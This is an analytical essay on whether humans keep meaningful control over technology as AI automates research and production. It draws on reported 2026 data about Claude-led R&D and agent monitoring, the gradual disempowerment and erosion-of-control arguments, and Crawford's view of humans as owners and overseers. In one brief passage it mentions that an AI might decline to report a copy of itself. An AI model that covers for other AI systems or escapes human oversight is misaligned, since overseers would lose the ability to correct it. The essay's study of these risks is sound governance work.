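# Can People Stay in the Loop of Technology Development Once AI Does the Research and Production?

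## What being in the loop of technology development means

Technology development is the chain of work that turns a question about how things behave into a product that people use and eventually throw away. Machines have long done much of the labour in this chain, while people have decided which question to ask, which design to build, what counts as safe, and whether to buy the product. In the mid-2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) began to take over some of these decisions, above all in software and in research on AI itself. If the trend continues, people could live in comfort, served by AI systems that follow their instructions, and still have almost no part in making the technology that shapes their lives. Whether this would happen is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what counts as having a part.

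### The life of a battery

Developing a sodium battery to store solar power at home, for example, starts with researchers who wonder whether sodium, which is cheap and plentiful, could replace lithium. A funding agency or a company has to agree that the question is worth three years of salaries. The researchers then choose which electrode materials to try, notice that one of them swells as it charges, and judge whether the swelling is only a nuisance or could help them understand the material.

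Engineers take over once a few battery cells work in the lab. They need a design that a factory can make by the million, and they weigh a longer life against a lower price or a smaller risk of fire. An engineer who accepts a heavier cell in exchange for a safer one makes that choice for the people who will use it. In the factory, operators run the machines that coat and dry the electrodes. Experienced operators can often spot a bad batch by eye, and they can stop the line. The firm's owners decide whether to build a second plant or close the first.

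Regulators choose the tests the battery must pass and where in a house it may hang. Buyers compare it with a lithium rival, or with having no battery, and their choices influence the next design. Households that own one decide when to charge it, whether to sell power back to the grid, and whether to repair a fault or replace the unit. Voters influence it less directly, by electing the people who set subsidies, tariffs and mining permits. After fifteen years, a recycler who has to prise apart glued cells complains to the manufacturer, whose engineers may use screws next time, and this feedback makes the chain a loop.

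### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop of a process when they take part in it and their judgement can change what happens next. Engineers and military planners often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a machine waits for a person's approval before each step. In that usage, a person is *on* the loop if the process runs without waiting for approval while they watch and can stop or redirect it. A person *out of* the loop can neither approve steps nor intervene, even if they receive reports afterwards.

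In the battery factory, an operator who must release each batch is in the loop in the narrow sense. An operator who watches screens and can press a stop button is on the loop. That operator still counts as in the loop in the broad sense, but only as long as stepping in works. If the button has no effect, or if the screens show trouble an hour after the damage, the operator is out of the loop. Someone can also be out of one loop but in another. The household has no say over how the factory runs its ovens, but it has a say in the market as long as it can buy something else.

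A person can be in the loop in name only. Suppose an AI system writes changes to the software that controls the battery's charging, and a safety engineer has to approve them. Her involvement is meaningful only if three conditions hold. First, she must understand the changes well enough to tell a dangerous version from a sound one, though she need not follow every line. Second, she must have enough time to review them. If 400 changes arrive in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Third, she must have the power to refuse, which means that her refusal actually stops the change, that she has some alternative to choose, and that she does not lose her job for refusing.

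All three are matters of degree, and improving one can weaken another. A machine-written summary of each change would save her time, but she would then be judging the summary rather than the change itself. The understanding needed also depends on the decision. A buyer can choose sensibly between two batteries on price, lifetime and fire risk without knowing any electrochemistry, but a regulator who set the fire test without that knowledge would be guessing.

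### Partial and full automation

Research is partially automated when AI does much of the work but people still fill roles the process needs. It is fully automated when AI carries out every step, from choosing the question to testing the result, and people add nothing the process needs. The difference depends on whether people are needed, however many are involved. Research in a laboratory full of scientists is fully automated if the work would not suffer without them. If one person picks the questions for ten thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), the research is partially automated as long as the agents could not have picked them as well. The distinction matters for policy because some critics, including the computer scientist Julian Togelius, object to full automation but welcome a good deal of partial automation.

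The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys made a similar distinction in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). In his "hybrid" scenario, people and computers do science together, so the methods and results have to take a form that human minds can handle. In his "automated" scenario, computers do the science by themselves and this constraint no longer applies. Humphreys thought science was in the hybrid state, which he considered the harder case for philosophy because people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

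His two scenarios do not correspond exactly to partial and full automation. A laboratory that needs people only to carry samples between machines is partially automated, but those people don't need to understand any of its science. Because people can be needed without understanding the work, the first of the three tests has to be applied separately.

### How far AI research had gone by late 2026

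The most detailed public figures are on AI research itself and come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed metrics that would let outsiders follow the work. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

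IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured whether Claude "led" a task. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human intervention. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

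Claude rated itself on a list of tasks that the company compiled, which is a reason to treat 26% as a rough figure. The increase is harder to dismiss. The same measure was below 1% in February, according to IT之家, or 1% in March, according to Reuters. Either way, the share rose more than twentyfold in about half a year. A share of the work is not the same as a share of the progress, because one good choice of direction may matter more than a hundred competent experiments.

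People were on the loop in the 26% that Claude led, and they still did part of the work in most of the rest. But people reviewed very few of the agents' individual actions. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. IT之家 reports that about 50 of those went to a human reviewer.

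Code shows the same shift over a longer period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their value. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate was also somewhat high.

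In two tests of AI doing research, people were left mostly with choosing the aims. In the first, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. The best model in May 2025 made it about 3 times faster, and a newer one in April 2026 made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company set the goal and the scoring method in advance. The second test was more open-ended and examined whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over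 cleanly to full-sized models.

Judgement also seems to be moving to AI, though the evidence is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the sample includes only moments when the researcher made a mistake, the results can show improvement between models but not that Claude generally has better judgement than a researcher.

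In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies, though it does accept access and computing credits. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

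*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution about the estimated speedup. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the argument.

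Forecasts go further than any of this. *Worthy Ancestors*, an essay replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that he gives a roughly 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated from end to end by the close of 2028. Clark reasons that most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and repeating, and that machines can do this. Others expect it sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's own automation figures to "plausibly near full automation" by the end of 2027. Todd's extrapolation is weak evidence because it rests on less than a year of data, and Clark has a stake in the company he is forecasting, though neither point shows that they are wrong.

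### Why experts read the same facts differently

METR's finding surprised some specialists and confirmed what others already believed. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Mowshowitz himself found a doubling unremarkable. This disagreement predates METR's figures. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together staff of leading AI companies, academics, officials and forecasters to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants repeatedly misunderstood one another because they had different models of how research works, and it describes four of these models.

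In two of the four versions, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and each gain helps produce the next. In the "explosion" version, productivity climbs to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times what people could manage alone, bottlenecks clear quickly, and human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. In the "fizzle" version, automation spreads in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off early.

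A third model borrows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a larger job. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work at 50 times human speed, research as a whole runs about 4.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would run only 5 times faster, because people would still do the remaining 20% at human speed. Those people stay closely involved. People also stay central in the fourth model, the "expanding pie", because as machines take over old tasks, researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of contribution that machines cannot yet make.

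A doubled pace fits all of these. It could be the early part of an exponential curve. It is also what Amdahl's formula gives if AI does half the work instantly and never does the other half. Toner and colleagues argue that people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can both fit almost any observation to their view. When models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp sees a limit to general intelligence, and the fast camp sees poor tooling that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over another set of tasks, the fast camp sees momentum, and the slow camp replies that those tasks were the easiest to specify and score. New data may therefore not settle the disagreement before the outcome is already clear.

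The speed of progress matters less to people's place in research than the argument about explosions suggests. People are almost as sure to lose their roles in the fizzle as in the explosion, but they keep them in the expanding pie even if research moves very fast. In these models, the outcome depends on whether there is still necessary work that machines can't do. Anthropic's figures for research judgement bear on that more directly than any measure of pace.

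These numbers all describe work done on computers, where an idea can become code, an experiment and a score within an hour. In 2026 AI also solved several famous problems in mathematics, another field that needs no physical equipment. Laboratories and factories are much further behind. Toner and colleagues describe "self-driving labs", in which machines choose and run physical experiments, as only starting to appear in fields such as materials science. Two obstacles slow the spread. AI may need large amounts of data from each new field before it performs well there, and many fields advance by trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. For example, a sodium cell that should last fifteen years takes a long time to wear out even under accelerated testing, and software cannot speed up the chemistry. Workshop participants disagreed about how far simulation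 could get around this delay. If it cannot, AI companies may automate their own research years before anything similar reaches battery plants, and governments would have those years to respond.

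## The argument that people outside production would neither use nor understand new technology

Suppose that AI systems come to run laboratories and factories as well as software projects, that they do as people tell them, and that everyone has enough to live on. Several writers on AI risk think people would still lose their agency, meaning the ability to form aims, choose between real alternatives and have the choice take effect. None of these writers makes the whole argument set out below, which combines what economists and philosophers have found about how people learn a technology with recent papers on how people could lose influence without any revolt by AI.

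1. AI does the research and runs the production.
2. Much new technology consists of producer goods, meaning the machines, materials, software and methods that go into making other things. People who do not produce never handle them.
3. People get most of their working understanding of a technology by making, using or repairing it.
4. So people outside production would understand little of the new technology.
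5. Steering a technology takes both understanding and leverage, and people's leverage has rested partly on the fact that others needed their work.
6. So people would lose agency over technology, even with obedient AI and a comfortable life.

The opening premise is a forecast, and most of the evidence for it so far comes from software. Whether it comes true also depends partly on what societies choose. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that societies favour specialised AI tools, which people use on particular problems, over agents that decide on people's behalf. In a society that did this, the premise would not hold. Anyone who expects automation to go ahead, though, has to ask whether the rest of the argument follows.

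### Technology that never reaches a shop

A household that buys a sodium battery sees a cabinet on the wall and an app, but not the machine that spreads electrode paste onto foil, the recipe for the paste, or the software that sorts good cells from bad. The machine, recipe and software may all change several times while the cabinet stays the same, and the household learns of the changes, if at all, through a lower price or a longer warranty.

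Most people already neither use nor understand most industrial technology. Few phone owners have ever seen the machines that print circuits onto silicon. But today people design, sell and operate industrial machines, and an operator may know the noise a machine makes before it jams. These people also vote, talk to their neighbours, change employers and start rival firms, so some of their knowledge spreads beyond the factory. If AI did all of those jobs, there would be no workers to spread that knowledge.

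There are exceptions. Some producer goods become consumer goods, as computers did, and a household can pay to use the same AI model that a factory uses. People also invent things at home. Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, surveyed British consumers with Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers for *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2012). They found that 6.1% of adults, about 2.9 million people, had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. But these people worked on things they could get hold of, such as tools and sports equipment, and hardly anyone has a foil coater to experiment with.

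### What people learn by making and using things

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of learning on the job in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He started from a regularity that aircraft engineers had noticed in the 1930s: the more airframes of one type a factory had built, the less labour the next one took. The hours needed for the *N*th airframe were roughly proportional to

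*N*^(−1/3),

so each doubling of the total cut the labour per airframe by about a fifth. Arrow's other example was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which went fifteen years without significant new investment and still raised its output per hour by about 2% a year. That adds up to a gain of about a third from what was largely the same plant. Arrow put it down to experience, and argued that people learn only by trying to solve problems, and therefore only while they are doing something.

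Some of what they learn is hard to write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he describes a machine for blowing light bulbs that he saw in Hungary. It did not produce a single flawless bulb for a whole year, although an identical machine was working well in Germany. The factory that bought it lacked the know-how of the people who ran the German machine.

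People who use a product also learn things about it that its makers cannot work out in advance. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this "learning by using" in *Inside the Black Box* (1982), and his main example was aircraft. Designers could not calculate exactly how a jet engine would wear over thousands of hours in the air. Airlines learned this by flying the engines and changed how they maintained them, and manufacturers used the same experience to change the next version.

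Users sometimes invent new technology themselves. For *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel traced important innovations to whoever first built them. Users had built 77% of the innovations in four kinds of scientific instrument, typically because a scientist needed a measurement that no instrument on the market could make. But manufacturers had built 94% of the innovations in tractor shovels.

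This evidence supports the claim that practice teaches, but less directly than it may seem. Arrow's curves measure hours of labour, and a crew can get faster without understanding any more. The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the records of the Liberty ships, American wartime freighters that had become another standard example, and found that new equipment explained a good part of the apparent learning (*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, 2001). Most of the inventive users in von Hippel's book were producers themselves, such as chip makers who improved their own process machines. If AI systems ran the chip plant, they, rather than people, would learn by doing and by using.

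People might still be able to learn some other way. Astronomers understand stars without making any, and pilots learn a great deal in simulators. An AI tutor with a good simulator could let anyone practise running a battery plant, even if no plant needed workers. This is a serious objection, because people could then understand production without being employed in it. However, few people spend years acquiring a skill that nobody will pay for or rely on, even if a simulator can teach it. A simulator also contains only the faults that its designers, human or AI, anticipated.

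The loss of skill and understanding could be hard to see as it happened. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that what people learn and practise depends on the AI around them, so each generation of AI systems helps shape the skills of the people who will use the next. Measuring what people and AI produce together does not reveal this change in skills. A battery firm's output could rise every year while its remaining engineers understood less and less of what the firm made.

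### Most people already use things they do not understand

Hardly anyone who takes a blood-pressure tablet could explain how it works, and no single person could build a phone from raw materials, yet people manage to use both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses the ways AI could end or permanently subordinate humanity, accepts that people can have meaningful agency without watching everything a system does or knowing how each part works. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge.

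The usual reply is that someone understands the tablet. A pharmacologist knows what the drug does to blood vessels, though researchers still dispute how some other drugs work, such as the diabetes medicine metformin. Regulators have read the trial data, and a pharmacist knows which medicines the tablet reacts with. A patient who doubts one expert can ask another. A court can make the company's chemists answer questions under oath, and a government can replace an official who makes a mistake. The patient's ignorance does little harm because other people, who also take tablets, have the knowledge the patient lacks.

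AI systems can also answer questions, and a dissatisfied customer can switch to another company's model. People could therefore still question and replace their sources of expertise after automation, but they might lose the ability to judge the answers. A patient cannot assess a pharmacologist's explanation, but a second pharmacologist can. If no people had that expertise, they could check one AI system's explanation only by asking another, which might have been trained on much the same data and make the same mistake.

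This makes the claim about understanding narrower than it first looks. It matters a great deal if the number of people who understand a particular technology falls from a few thousand to none, but it may not matter much if the average person understands less technology than today. A few hundred experts, paid to keep up with work they no longer do, might preserve most of the protection that patients and phone owners have now. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that societies would not keep these experts or would not listen to them.

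### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of that reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title is their name for a process in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated grab for power by AI or a sudden jump in its abilities. They focus on those three systems but note that one could make a similar argument about research or law.

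The argument has six core claims. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though this isn't guaranteed. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. If enough goes wrong together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

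The argument depends mostly on the claim that people exert influence without trying. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers and baristas want wages, and the buyer has money because somebody wants the buyer's work. If AI does the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers unless a government redirects it.

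Firms would have strong reasons to go along with this. They can copy AI labour for the cost of computing power and run it all night without paying minimum wages or social security contributions. A firm that insists on close human oversight risks losing to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in human skill at it, making the takeover more likely. This is one answer to the question about the few hundred experts. If a battery company and its potential recruits expect it to need no electrochemists in ten years, the company has little reason to train any now and students have little reason to enter the field.

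States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need drove rulers to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse an order. They note that rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other rents instead of their citizens' taxes, need those citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on automated police would need its population even less than an oil state does.

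Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea can spread without healthy human communities to carry it. The paper gives a minor early example, "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

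Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these systems would hold each other in check, with the state, for instance, protecting people whom the economy no longer needs. Influence across systems can just as easily work against the public. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and attitudes to smoking. Using one system to make up for another may also only move the problem. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies, governments and individuals also all face the same incentives to hand work to AI, so people cannot count on one system staying sound while they repair another.

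Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms this outcome could take. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. In relative disempowerment, which is milder, people stay rich and may get richer, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. The argument about technology assumes that people live well, so it depends only on the relative form.

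Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of this and thinks the paper understates it, though he considers taxes less important than the paper does. He thinks ordinary people have leverage because of what they could do if pushed, such as rebelling or not turning up for work. He stresses that people could lose this leverage even if the AI systems understood and obeyed their instructions and did not conspire. He also doubts that human overseers would help much if they did not understand what was happening, because they would know that they could not make good decisions and that they might lose their jobs for arguing with the AI or slowing it down.

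### How much depends on being needed

History gives the leverage claim some support, but less than the rentier example suggests. Political scientists disagree even about oil. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while.

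Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because as a group they do little paid work, yet governments court them for their votes. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and that the state still needs those workers. History cannot settle the matter, because no country with elections has ever been able to do without human labour. People who own companies or have money to spend may also keep some leverage without working.

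People would presumably also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas theories of social conflict predict opposition that changes the path. This criticism is fair and weakens any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it matters less if the opposition comes late. Strikes work by withholding labour, so they become less effective as automation proceeds. Resistance would therefore work best early, before people had much to complain about.

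Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why that moment might pass unnoticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about national security, but a short passage describes what they call the erosion of control. AI systems begin by writing emails and handling administration, and later supervise departments and supply chains. Once firms run by AI set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to take back control, and turning the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Armed forces would also find it hard to reverse course, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible at the time.

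Hendrycks and colleagues support this with reasoning, without data, and assume that competition leaves little room to choose a slower path. Their main addition is the idea that people could lose the ability to take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this from the loss of influence itself by using two quantities. *H* measures how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the probability, under the assumed conditions, that they avoid losing it permanently. Someone under anaesthetic has an *H* of about zero for an hour but a high *Q*, because they will wake up and can then dismiss the surgeon. In the erosion-of-control argument, *Q* falls because people who leave decisions to AI also lose the skills and fallback systems they would need to change their minds.

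### What a panel of experts made of the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts rate the risks anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It also covers the possibility that people might come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". Of the experts, 127 said that this risk was within their expertise.

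For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each was over a five-year period. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information, so loss of agency was not among them. Assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from loss of agency at between 5% and 10% on average.

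That is a large number for a catastrophe within five years, but it is weak evidence about whether the argument is right. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The experts also had different harms in mind. One, who cited gradual disempowerment, gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 5% with them. Another was worried about suicides among people who turn to AI for emotional support. Five years is also a short window for judging a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that raters may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change. One expert listed loss of agency among the top three concerns because it might be neglected during those five years, even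 though they could be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

### If AI obeys and life is good

The argument so far doesn't establish that comfortable people with obedient AI would have lost anything. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, tries to establish this by imagining AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people can. Ignoring its advice leads to worse results, so people follow it on what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, until they lose the skill of deciding for themselves. Krook compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot.

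Krook assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. He supports this by citing the slave owners of the American South who said that their slaves were happy. Hardly anyone now thinks that happiness, even if it had been real, would have justified slavery. The comparison counts against the view that only contentment matters, but it counts less against someone who follows a good adviser, because that person, unlike a slave, is free to stop. Many people would also take the bargain without feeling diminished. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests retirees as an example of people who find identity and purpose outside paid work, and retirees do not usually feel that they have lost their freedom.

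Whether people can end the arrangement seems to matter more here than how often they decide for themselves. Someone can ask a court to end an ordinary conservatorship. People who had handed technology development to AI would keep their agency in a similar sense if they could dismiss or redirect the AI and had some idea of what would follow. That would require both understanding and leverage. A population that did not know how its food, power and medicine were produced might have the legal right to dismiss the systems that supplied them but no safe way to do so.

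### One mistaken aim in two battery companies

Even when everyone follows instructions, a company can end up with the wrong product because it asked for the wrong thing. Suppose a company decides to make the cheapest home battery that will keep 80% of its capacity for fifteen years. The best design uses cheap cells, which last that long only if the software never charges them above 60%. The battery meets every target, but most customers wanted it to get them through power cuts, and nobody wrote that down. A full 10-kilowatt-hour battery would run a house that draws 500 watts for 20 hours, but one charged to 60% would run it for 12 hours at most.

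In one company, people do the work with help from AI. In the other, AI does all the research and production, and a human manager sets the goal. Regulators could catch the mistake at either company, so the table leaves them out.

| Who could notice | People do the work | AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests the cells | Sees that they last only at 60% and wonders what customers will think | Nobody in this role |
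| Engineer who sets the charging limit | Knows what the limit costs in a power cut | Nobody in this role |
| Factory worker who checks finished units | Asks why a "full" battery is not full | Nobody in this role |
| Fitter who installs and repairs them | Hears complaints from many homes | Nobody in this role |
| Manager who set the aim | Hears from the staff and can change the aim | Reads that the design met every target |
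| Household | Runs out of power early and calls the fitter | Runs out of power early and asks the app |

Six kinds of people could notice the problem in the company with human staff, but only the manager and the household could in the automated one, and both are badly placed to see what is wrong. The manager's report is full of good results, and the household cannot tell whether a design decision or a faulty unit is to blame. The engineer would have known the cause at once and could have suggested a remedy, such as charging the battery fully when a storm is coming.

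If each of them independently has a 20% chance of noticing the problem and speaking up, the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. With two, it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The 20% is an invented figure. Colleagues often share blind spots, so the real advantage of having six would probably be smaller.

The automated company could also close the gap by telling its AI systems to look for mistakes in the aims they receive. If they caught this kind of mistake 59% of the time, the company would do as well as its rival. They might catch it much more often, since they could read every complaint battery owners had ever posted. Customers would then get a better battery sooner, though they would have had little part in producing it. If the systems missed the mistake, the correction would have to start with a customer who knew only that the power had run out early. The company would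 have more reason to listen if that customer could buy a battery from someone else.

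## The view that people can stay on as managers, owners and buyers

Workers replaced by AI at a battery factory could still influence it by directing the AI systems, owning shares in the company, or refusing to buy its batteries. Jason Crawford (2025) argues in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that roles like these could give people more influence over technology than their jobs did. Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and he takes the prospect of very capable AI as seriously as the pessimists do.

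### Moving up a level

In Crawford's account, people move up one level of management each time AI learns to do their current work. A software engineer first becomes the leader of a team of AI programmers, and a researcher becomes the head of a laboratory of AI scientists. Once AI can lead those teams, people move up again and run companies. Crawford thinks far more people could run companies than can today, because AI employees would be cheap and wouldn't need to be recruited, motivated or persuaded to stay. An electrochemist with an idea for a battery now has to find investors and hire staff before she can test it on customers, but with AI employees she might need only the idea and some savings.

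When AI can run the company too, people would still be above the chief executive, as owners. They would decide on the company's goals, communicate them and judge whether the company is meeting them. Crawford writes that humanity as a whole would be the "board of directors for the economy and the world".

He adds the condition that people must actually govern and not be "just along for the ride". He warns of a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after humans who have grown fat and passive. To avoid this, he says, people should make AI advisers justify their advice, check facts for themselves, sometimes in great detail, and replace models that do badly. AI systems that act on their own should report regularly, face audits, and be able to blow the whistle on dangerous orders, whether from a person or another AI.

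Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could oversee AI labour at the speed and scale they expect. Crawford replies that AI also helps people follow the changes it speeds up. It can summarise events, model threats and explain laws that people already struggle to understand without a lawyer. AI systems can also check one another. One can simulate another's battery pack design to look for flaws, and several can debate a decision in front of a panel of AI judges. Because this would be cheap, people could run checks that nobody bothers with today, such as verifying every reference in every published paper. Crawford adds that the checking would require a variety of models, since an AI might decline to report a copy of itself.

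The move up to manager has already begun. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) describes a job advertisement from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for one person to do the work of an entire think tank with the help of AI agents. Cowen expects people to be busy for a long time rebuilding institutions around AI. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects AI to spread faster than that but still take more than a year or two.

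People can be busy without being in the loop, though. Two of the jobs that Cowen expects to grow are gathering data for AI and taking part in experiments, for example as a test subject for new drugs. Test subjects are essential to a drug trial but make no decisions about it. People may not hold the higher-level jobs for long either. When Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with its researchers' wrong turns, it was examining the kind of judgement that the head of a laboratory is supposed to supply.

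Running a company may also be harder than Crawford expects. A commenter on his original essay at Roots of Progress, who had founded three start-ups, had tried to build a business with AI and found that it sped up execution but helped little in finding opportunities or customers. The commenter thought this was because a sales insight stops working once everyone has it. Similarly, excellent AI staff would give a would-be battery maker no advantage if every competitor could hire the same staff.

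### What a board of directors relies on

The board is a sensible model for Crawford to choose, because directors already oversee people who know much more about the business than they do, and they have very little time to do it. Crawford estimates that by about 2037 the United States could have enough computing power for 100 AI assistants per person. If each assistant worked around the clock at human speed, the 100 together would do 2,400 hours of work a day, and an owner who spent eight hours a day on oversight would have 12 seconds for each hour of work. The directors of a company with 100,000 employees have far less time per hour of work. They can still oversee the company because they don't have to inspect the work themselves, and they can rely on their own experience, independent auditors and the power to dismiss the chief executive.

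Experience matters most when the managers are hiding something. Theranos, an American blood-testing company that collapsed in 2018, had a board with two former secretaries of state and a Marine general, but hardly anyone who knew about laboratory testing. Young employees who had worked in the laboratory, rather than the directors, discovered that the company's machines gave unreliable results. One of them, Tyler Shultz, told his grandfather George Shultz, who was on the board and did not believe him.

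A fully automated laboratory would have no young employees to report problems. AI whistleblowers might do this instead, but the directors would still have to decide whether to believe them. The first people to govern automated companies would have experience from before automation. Their successors would have to get experience some other way or govern without it.

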